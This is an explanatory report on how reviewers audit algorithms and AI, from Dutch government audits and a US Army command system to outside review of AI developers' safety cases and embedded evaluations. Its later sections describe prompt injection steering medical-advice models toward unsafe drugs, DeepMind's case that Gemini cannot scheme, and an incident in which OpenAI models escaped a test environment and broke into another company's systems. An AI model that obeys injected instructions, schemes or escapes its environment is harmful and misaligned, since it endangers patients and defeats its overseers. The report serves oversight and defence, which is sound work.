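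The team gave security little attention. It noted that the software might be vulnerable to attack and that its opacity made this hard to judge, but reported no test. In its ten issues, the team never mentioned that the software had failed to analyse a quarter of the calls, although the trial paper reports this. The assessment also contains technical errors, which shows that even a large team needs someone to check the technical details. It calls the low share of correct alerts "low sensitivity", although sensitivity was the software's strength, and it suggests that explanations might refer to breath sounds, which the final version of the software did not use.

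### A broad review without a verdict

The team's breadth was useful because engineers alone might not have asked whether callers should know that software was analysing their calls, or whether the trial needed ethics approval. An ethics committee had waived that requirement. The team also found that the tool had no CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and advised the service to ask the authorities whether it needed one as a medical device.

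The review's breadth also made it hard to finish. Zicari and colleagues say they would have discussed the issues "interminably" if they had not had to match them to the guidelines. But putting the accent problem under "fairness" does not show how many arrests the service is missing. The labels could also mislead readers. The team called the conflict between fairness and accuracy a "true dilemma", meaning that any such system would face it, but the team also advised collecting more varied training data, which could improve both.

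The assessment ended by recommending that the service explain alerts, broaden the data, check the legal position, involve patients and callers, and study how dispatchers' questions affect the tool. It gave no pass or fail, and did not advise whether to keep using the tool in the meantime. That was a serious omission, because the service had put it into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial results came out.

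Reviewers have reasons not to give a grade, but they can still answer the owner's immediate question. There is no accepted standard for how much a tool must improve recognition to be worth using, and a pass could have given false reassurance about everything the team had not tested. Participation in Z-Inspection is also voluntary, so the threat of a public fail might keep away the organisations that most need a review. Without giving a grade, the team could have advised using the tool only in a further trial until it met stated conditions, because it had no proven benefit, many false alarms and a suspected gap between languages. The service could have set the conditions itself, such as a minimum gain in recognition, a limit on the gap between languages and servers able to handle nearly every call.

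### What happened to the tool

According to Gregers, Kjølbye and colleagues (2022), in *Forbedring af overlevelsen efter hjertestop uden for hospital*, the Copenhagen region made the tool standard despite the trial and paid more attention to how staff used it. North Denmark was working on a similar system. Corti describes the Copenhagen project as a success.

The evidence for such tools has not improved much. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and neither showed a consistent improvement. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data or checked its calibration.

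Seattle now uses Corti's software for a different purpose. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that since December 2023 it has prompted dispatchers to transfer callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line. Callers do not know the software is being used, and the city has not reviewed it under its surveillance law. Corti announced that transfers had risen by 50%, which the fire department later corrected to 32%. The department has no figures on whether patients are better or worse off.

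A wrong prompt in Seattle may delay an ambulance for somebody who needs it, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen may send one unnecessarily. Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, said in 2025 that the next step was to use the prompts for more serious calls. Seattle could first repeat the Copenhagen design by showing the prompts in a random half of calls, and this time track every patient's outcome, including those of patients the software does not flag.

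## Dutch government algorithms and a US Army command system: checking security

Neither the team that assessed Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software nor the inspectors who found the faults in OxRec reported a security test. They learned a good deal about how the software behaved, but not whether somebody could have altered it. Two other reviewers started with that question. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending independently of the ministries, has audited government algorithms since 2021. In 2025 a senior US Army official assessed a prototype command system that contractors were building for the Army. Both reviewers found system owners who could not show who had access to what.

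### How the Court of Audit tests an algorithm

The Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up in 2021 with the help of many government organisations. It has five parts:

- Governance covers the algorithm's purpose, who is responsible for it, what suppliers have agreed to and whether anyone monitors it.
- Model and data covers whether the algorithm does what its owner intended, and whether the data are accurate, representative and free of unwanted bias.
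- Privacy covers the legal basis for using personal data, and whether the owner collects more than it needs.
- IT general controls are organisation-wide controls on matters such as access, software changes and back-ups.
- Ethics has no questions of its own. The Court links its four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) to questions in the other parts.

The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Court's full report in Dutch on nine algorithms, explains the scoring. Auditors first rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or another measure reduces it. At least two people make each assessment, the whole team compares the results, and the organisation can respond with more evidence. An algorithm fails if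 it has one high risk on an important element, such as access control, even if its privacy paperwork is good.

For access rights, the Court's questions include whether the owner removes rights when people leave or change jobs, whether an authorised person grants them, and whether anyone can reach the underlying database directly. An auditor could turn these questions into a test like this:

1. Take the list of accounts from the system itself, since a manager's spreadsheet may be out of date.
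2. Match every account to a named employee and that person's current job. A shared administrator account fails, because the log cannot show which person used it.
3. Pick a sample of people who left or changed jobs, and compare the date of each move with the date the account lost its rights.
4. Check who approved each right, and whether anyone can both make a change to the algorithm and approve it.
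5. Look for ways around the application, such as a password that opens the database.

The sample in step 3 has to be large enough to detect leavers who kept their access. If one in ten did, a random sample of 25 would still miss all of them about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵).

The Court relied on documents, interviews and what its auditors saw during those interviews. This evidence can establish whether an owner has control of its system, but it does not replace hiring someone to try to break in, because a server can have a known vulnerability even when the organisation's list of accounts is flawless.

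### Nine algorithms in 2022

The Court chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. The results therefore can't be generalised to the whole government.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Passed |
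| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of claims for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
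| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |

The three algorithms that passed are all technically simple. They show that a government body can meet the requirements, but not that it can do so with a complex model. The only two complex algorithms, one for predicting crime and one for checking photographs, both failed.

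Six organisations could not tell whether only the staff who needed access had it, or whether only the right people could change the algorithm. The summary in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) makes the stronger claim that they did not know which staff had access. The Court reported a lack of control, but did not report any misuse.

The business support scheme's algorithm approved low-risk claims without any official involved, and the money arrived within five days. Someone able to raise the threshold for "high risk" unnoticed could have had doubtful claims paid without review. Officials would have seen fewer difficult cases and could easily have mistaken this for an improvement.

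Outsourcing made the problem worse. The identity office had hired a supplier to build and run its photograph checker, but the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which variables the algorithm used and could not check whether it still worked. The fine collection agency also depended on another organisation, the vehicle registry, but it had a written agreement on the quality of the service and regularly monitored performance and disruptions.

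The auditors also found that some organisations did not compare what went into an algorithm with what came out. They assumed everything was fine if there were no error messages. But if a system receives 10,000 applications and produces 9,990 decisions, ten people may be waiting for an answer even though no error message appeared. Comparing the two totals would reveal the gap, whether the cause was a bug or an employee deleting records.

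When the Court asked the organisations how they protected an algorithm, they often pointed to their general IT controls. The Court considered this too generic, because an algorithm needs specific protection against changes to it and manipulation of its data.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings. In the meantime, she asked the ministries to have their chief information officers and privacy officers judge whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the Court's audit, and their answers satisfied her. This was quick, and stopping a benefits algorithm may make people wait longer for their money. But these officers were not independent of the organisations under review, and the Court had just found that those organisations could not show they had the controls in question.

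Several organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit replied that its requirements came from existing law and standards, including the international security standard ISO/IEC 27002. In its news release, the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions.

### iTrechter, a police system for number plates

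Four years later, the Court applied the framework to another police system. iTrechter (roughly "iFunnel") searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns, called profiles, that may indicate crime. When a vehicle matches a profile, the system reports a hit, and officers decide whether to act on it. They cannot use police powers based on a hit alone and must also observe other suspicious behaviour.

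For its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (May 2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer checked 48 risks in how a team that patrols motorways and other main routes uses the system. The police controlled most of these risks fully or partly. They have good safeguards against outdated rules: a public prosecutor has to approve each profile beforehand, no profile may run for more than a year, and the team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them.

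The police could not properly show that all the IT systems behind iTrechter were fully secure. The software is so outdated that in the worst case it could fail beyond repair, and the police have been planning to replace it for five years. The Court also saw a risk in how the police manage access rights, because there are few administrators, which makes it harder to ensure that one person checks another's changes.

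Members of parliament asked whether the police had explained why they could not show that the system was secure. The Court answered in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that parts of the software and the underlying components are so old that the police cannot always show that the system follows standard security principles. This makes replacement more urgent, since better paperwork would not solve the problem.

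The police had also not done the data protection assessment that the law requires for such large-scale processing. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data, although every profile had a clear purpose. They had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile uses no ethnic data but still selects one group more often.

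The motorway team does not record what its hits lead to, so nobody can calculate how many hits officers follow up or how many of those uncover a crime. This is mainly a problem for judging effectiveness, but it also affects security, because the police would have no normal success rate for comparison if somebody tampered with a profile so that it missed certain cars.

The Court did not examine the cameras. A full security review would include them, because a criminal may find it easier to put a false plate on a car than to break into a police computer. The reviewer could drive cars with known plates past the cameras, count the reading errors and see which of those errors produce a false hit.

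The justice minister replied to the Court on 29 April 2026. The main letter covers national security strategy, delays in criminal cases and convictions recorded under the wrong name, and an annex covers algorithms. The police know that the software is outdated and still intend to replace it, as they have for five years. Their plan would be more convincing with a date and a budget.

### The customs profiles

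Dutch customs uses thousands of risk profiles to choose which shipments to inspect. Hundreds of them are designed to find strategic goods, which are weapons, other military equipment and products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips. The profiles are fairly simple rules that do not learn from data. They are applied to fields in a company's declaration, such as the type of goods and the countries of the sender and recipient, and a match normally leads to an order to inspect the shipment.

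The results here were much worse than for iTrechter. The auditors checked 50 risks. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) reports that customs met none of the standards for IT controls, which cover access rights, separation of duties, passwords, security of components, software changes, logging and back-ups. The Court concluded that unauthorised people might be able to access and change the algorithm, and that customs would not be able to find out who had changed what, or when.

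Customs could not show that the profiles worked, either. Most of the profiles the auditors examined had one hit or none in 2024. Another was set up wrongly, so all but one of its hits came from a different profile, and the inspection that followed the remaining hit found nothing. One profile had 31 hits, some of which customs considered justified. When customs evaluated these profiles, it mainly counted hits and inspections and did not look at what the inspectors had found.

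Poor access control is riskier when a profile rarely produces hits, because tampering is harder to notice. Suppose a smuggler bribes an employee to remove one product code from a profile that averages one hit a year, and the hits stop. If hits occur at random, even the unaltered profile would have none in about 37% of years (e⁻¹), so a year without hits would hardly seem suspicious. Without a log, nobody could find the change later.

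An inexpensive remedy would be for customs to write a few artificial declarations for each profile, some that should trigger it and some that should not, and run them every night in a test environment with the current settings. Staff would see the next morning if a profile had failed to trigger, whether because of a bribe or a mistake. The same test should have caught the profile that was set up wrongly. The people who can edit the profiles should not be able to edit the test declarations.

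Customs also depends heavily on others for its IT. It uses 219 applications, many of which run on the tax administration's systems. The Court found that Customs knew too little about the risks and about the measures its partners had taken, but added that the systems may still be resilient.

In his reply, the finance minister agreed that customs needs a better view of its own digital security and promised firmer agreements, reporting and monitoring. He said that customs was improving the work processes between the departments involved in the profiles. He also wrote that there was no indication that the tax administration's services fell short on IT resilience, but this is weak reassurance because the Court had criticised customs for lacking the information to judge that.

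On 31 August 2026 the finance ministry sent parliament a confidential letter about the profiles, which it announced in *Verzending vertrouwelijke brief over risicoprofielen Douane* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The Court had also withheld details of how the profiles work. This secrecy is reasonable, since a smuggler who knew the rules could write a declaration that avoids them. But the public then has to rely on reviewers with full access. Customs could still publish how many of its profiles pass a nightly test without revealing what any of them is designed to detect.

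### The US Army's prototype command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army programme to combine the information commanders use, such as unit positions and sensor readings, so that they can decide faster. In 2025 the Army gave the defence technology company Anduril a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype for one division. Anduril's partners included Palantir, which makes data analysis software.

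On 5 September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer assessed the prototype in an internal memo. The public knows its contents through press accounts, mainly by Reuters and the trade publication Breaking Defense that October. According to Reuters, the memo made three main criticisms:

- Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need for the information.
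- The system did not log what users did, so the Army could not trace misuse.
- It hosted third-party applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

The memo concluded that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing. The first two faults make each other worse. Without access limits, one stolen password exposes everything, and nobody can find out afterwards what the thief read if there are no logs. The numbers of weaknesses are harder to interpret because code-scanning tools often raise false alarms, so 200 unassessed findings could include many that don't matter or a few that would let an attacker in.

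Anduril replied that the report was an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process that had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Army officials told Breaking Defense that they had dealt with the critical problems.

Anduril has a point, since a prototype exists partly to expose such faults while they are still easy to fix. Palantir's reply may also be true, but it addresses a narrower question, because each component can be sound while the assembled system gives every user access to everything. Reviewers could settle the matter by repeating the same checks on the new version, for example by logging in as a junior user, trying to open restricted files and looking for those attempts in the log.

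The reviewer worked for the Army, which was buying the system, and not for the companies that built it. The reviewer therefore had advantages that the Copenhagen team lacked, such as access to the system and a position from which to demand changes. The Army also wanted the programme to succeed, which makes the reviewer's harsh verdict more credible. The later assurances that the problems were under control came from people who shared that interest, and the assurances served it. They therefore deserve less weight than the original findings until someone outside the programme confirms them.

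### What ordinary security checks leave out

The reported faults in NGC2 and most of those in the customs profiles could also have occurred in a payroll system, and ordinary IT controls would fix them. A system that learns from data or processes free text needs further checks in at least three areas.

The first is the origin of the training data. The Court asks whether the data are representative, whether they contain unwanted bias and whether the organisation controls them. A security reviewer also needs to know who could write to the records when the developers collected them. If a hospital trained a model in 2026 on records from 2023, a complete list of current accounts would not show who could edit those records in 2023. The reviewer would need the access lists and logs from that time, or at least a copy of the data from a source that the same people could not have altered.

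The reviewer also has to check who can change the model, as well as who can change the code. In a rule-based system like the customs profiles, a change means editing a rule. Somebody can change a trained model's behaviour by replacing its weights file, retraining it on new data, moving the alert threshold or rewriting a language model's instructions. A log of code changes may not record any of these actions.

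If the owner runs the model itself, the reviewer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved file and compare it with that of the file in use. If even one weight differs, the fingerprints will not match. If a vendor runs the model, the owner often can't see the file, but it can ask the vendor to keep the version unchanged and rerun the same few hundred cases every week. This will catch large changes, though it could miss a backdoor that none of those cases triggers.

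Finally, text that the system reads may contain instructions that steer it, which is called prompt injection, and access controls offer limited protection against this. For example, a nurse might ask a model to summarise a referral letter that contains a hidden instruction. The nurse and the model both have permission to read the letter, and the log shows an ordinary request from an authorised account. An outsider has therefore influenced the model's advice even though every access control worked as intended.

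Broad access makes such an attack more harmful. If a command system with the faults described in the NGC2 memo used a language model to summarise intercepted messages, the enemy would write part of the model's input, and the model might be able to open everything its user could.

### A test of prompt injection in medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues independently tested how often such attacks succeed when language models give medical advice. Their paper, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, appeared in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in 12 clinical scenarios. In half of the 216 conversations, a program inserted manipulative text into the patient's messages. The other half served as a comparison. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended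 the unsafe or unsuitable treatment that the attacker wanted.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), and the effect persisted in 75 of the 108 (69.4%) when the conversation continued. They worked every time against two models and in 30 of 36 conversations against the third. They worked almost as often (33 of 36) in the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs that cause severe birth defects.

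The researchers also tried a different kind of attack on three of the leading models of the time, holding five conversations with each in a scenario about safety in pregnancy. The attack succeeded in all five conversations with two of the models and in four of the five with the third. These samples are too small to rank the models, since even five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 55%. But they do show that the weakness was not confined to small, cheap models.

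The 94.4% success rate applies only to attacks that have already reached the model. A real patient's chance of getting dangerous advice also depends on how often an attacker can insert text into a conversation. That might require a malicious browser extension, for example, or control of a document that the model reads. The 108 conversations covered only 12 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than the total suggests, and other medical questions could give a different rate.

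The test also had no clinician to catch the bad advice. In a hospital, a pharmacist would probably stop a prescription for a drug known to cause birth defects if the record showed that the patient was pregnant. A subtler change, such as moving a patient down a waiting list, might go unnoticed. A reviewer could measure how often this happens by planting harmless test instructions in each kind of document the system reads, then counting how many change the model's advice and how many of those changes the staff notice.

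## General-purpose AI models: checking a developer's safety argument

A tool that a hospital buys to summarise referral letters may be a thin layer of software on top of a general-purpose model. The vendor writes the instructions and designs the screens, but another company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trained the model. Usually neither the hospital nor the vendor can inspect the model's training data or weights, and one hospital has little power to demand better terms from a large AI developer.

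A reviewer should still test the tool on the hospital's own letters. But such a test cannot show whether the developer protects the model from tampering, or how it decided that the model was safe to release. To find that out, the reviewer depends on the developer's claims and on anyone who has checked them. US banks are in the same position, and their model risk guidance doesn't help because it excludes generative AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

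### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One for the referral tool might look like this (the figures are invented):

- Claim: when a letter mentions an urgent symptom, the tool leaves it out of the summary less than 0.5% of the time.
- Evidence: staff tested the tool on 600 letters that each mentioned an urgent symptom, and it left out none.
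- Argument: if n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is 3/600, or 0.5%. The result carries over to daily use if the 600 letters resemble the real ones and the model stays the same.
- Doubt: all 600 letters were typed, but a fifth of the letters that reach the hospital are scans of handwriting.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. Here, the doubt is that the tool may miss the symptom more often in scans than in typed letters. If it misses the symptom in 5% of the scans, its overall miss rate is 1%, twice the limit, even if it never fails on a typed letter. Testing another 600 typed letters would not resolve this doubt. The hospital could test the tool on scans, or limit the claim to typed letters and have a nurse read the rest.

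The argument also assumes that the model stays the same, which is up to the developer.

### The review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended, because this would require two abilities and the model lacked at least one.

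The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from DeepMind's public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. It aims for an argument so complete that no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. The main steps were:

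1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody influenced the others.
2. The team worked out what DeepMind was claiming, about which system, and for which decision.
3. It made its own analysis of how the system could cause harm, to compare with DeepMind's.
4. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed the defeaters and then criticised each other's work.
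5. The team judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim.
6. It wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the system.

Many of the problems in the final report were already on the lists from step 1, and the reviewers with the most relevant experience had spotted more of them. The formal weighing in step 5 made the reviewers think harder, but they found little direct use for its output. A hospital or regulator with little time would probably do best to have several experienced people read the case separately and pool their doubts.

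### What the reviewers found

The main claim was too vague to check. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm at all, but in the text it mostly limited this to harm through secret action and added "almost certainly". DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case, so the team set its own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The team also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

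DeepMind also did not specify whether the claim covered only the model or included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A mistake could do far more damage if the model were used across Google, so a safety claim covering that use would need stronger evidence.

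The team judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities in real use. DeepMind also assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, and supported this with a brief analogy instead of cases. The team offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the team's own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate, hidden action, the main subject of DeepMind's paper.

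The reviewers also criticised the either-or form of the argument, which requires showing only that the model lacks one of two abilities. This may provide less protection than it appears to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has each ability. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 4%. If a single flaw in the testing could have hidden both abilities, the chance could be as high as 20%.

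According to Barrett and colleagues, systems that could cause severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion tests without a failure. More testing would not have been enough, so the team also wanted other evidence, such as how the company controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a release.

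DeepMind had already listed some of the doubts but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for deploying a system. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of the gaps, such as the missing list of hazards, are much less serious. The team praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field. The reviewers showed that the published argument was too weak to justify deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not show that the model was dangerous.

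The team recommended that developers state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the model it covers, what evidence would overturn it and which changes would make it invalid. Reviewers should ideally be able to run their own tests, or at least see logs and examples of failures. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers. The team also wanted several rounds of questions and answers, because closer contact could have let it send the safety case back early instead of spending weeks reconstructing what was missing. A hospital can ask its vendor most of the same questions, and it learns something useful even if the vendor cannot name the model version.

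### Three kinds of outside assessment

When a developer says that outside experts assessed its model, it can mean very different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) names three functions of such assessments. The forum is an industry body of AI developers, so it describes what its members do or are considering and sets no requirements.

In confirmation, assessors check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion, as the DeepMind reviewers did. For the referral tool, they could repeat the test on the 600 letters and ask why all of them were typed. Rerunning a test needs almost the same version of the model and full records of the original procedure. Reading documents needs less access, but it would not have revealed the swapped formulas in OxRec.

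In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods, including attacks. They might collect new letters from other hospitals and hide instructions in some of them. They need more hands-on access, sometimes to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and the result depends heavily on their skill.

Supplementation means that outsiders provide expertise the developer lacks. For example, a cardiologist might help the vendor list the symptoms that count as urgent. This help could improve the tool more than either of the other functions, but a buyer should not count it as an independent review, because the cardiologist has not checked anyone's conclusion.

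### How much access an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link an auditor's access to the conclusions that the auditor can support.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of the model, some non-public information | "We found no evidence of this dangerous ability in three weeks of testing" | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; undisclosed systems |
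| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, internal records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and the right to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
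| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given investment. They thought the two highest levels might be ready during 2027 but were unsure.

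The DeepMind review would not qualify even for AAL-1, because the reviewers had only public documents and a few clarifications, yet it found serious gaps. Finding a flaw in a published argument takes much less access than confirming that a system is safe. A buyer should therefore be most demanding about access when the auditor's conclusion is favourable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also supports this, citing research suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs detect too few of the risks.

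Even an AAL-4 audit would not measure how often the hospital's summaries leave out a symptom, because an audit of the developer does not cover the vendor's instructions, the scanner or the nurse's workload. An audit can also cover a company's safest product and miss a riskier one. The hospital's reviewer should check that the audited version and settings match the ones the vendor uses.

### Audits up to December 2026

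Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because many risks arise earlier and depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo is not neutral, since it carries out the deeper reviews it recommends, but the first reviews inside AI companies support its argument.

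*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these reviews. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

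The heads of both companies then promised to host outside evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, a clear example of confirmation.

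OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but critics say the company is offering much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such reviews, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Limited access is reasonable for a pilot, but an assessor would learn from interviews and messages whether staff follow the written procedures, so any favourable finding about those procedures would need a caveat.

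More audits are likely to follow. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Charnock and colleagues also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and an EU code of practice that requires signatories to use independent evaluators.

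### Secrecy, cost and independence

Developers have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who works inside one company could carry its methods to a rival, and that a published account of its defences could help attackers. But reviewers may need the same information to judge the risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Developers also have power over uninvited reviewers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

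Charnock and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which the developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive details, but the evaluator would control the rest of the report and say whether the missing details affect its conclusions. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which at least lets readers judge how much its findings cover.

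Cost is a weaker objection, because customers can share an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. No hospital could pay that for one tool, but if 1,000 hospitals rely on the same model, a $1 million audit works out to $1,000 per hospital.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do this work well. METR took part in both early reviews and is one of OpenAI's four new assessors, so anything it tends to overlook could be missed in several audits. Many qualified people also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*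 (Curi, 2026) reports a different complaint, that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Such ties could influence which risks an auditor looks for, even without a financial conflict, so a hospital cannot assume that the auditor has examined everyday medical errors.

Companies also choose and usually pay their own auditors, so those auditors may have the same reason to be lenient as Enron's auditor did, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Letting a regulator or a group of insurers assign the auditor would go further, because a company could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

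### When the model changes after the review

DeepMind said its safety case would also cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable limit. Barrett and colleagues see a deeper problem with DeepMind's argument that the model was safe because it lacked certain abilities. Some of those abilities also make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to add them, and the safety case could stop applying if it succeeds.

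Changes to a model's instructions or filters can also make a review out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a full review of the company's management once or twice a year, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes daily.

The hospital can do its own version of this by rerunning its test letters after every update, but it needs enough of them. Suppose an update causes the tool to miss 1% of urgent symptoms. A rerun of 100 letters would show no misses about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a rerun of all 600 would show none only about 0.2% of the time. The hospital's contract should require notice of each update and enough time to run the full set, including scans, before nurses start using the new version.
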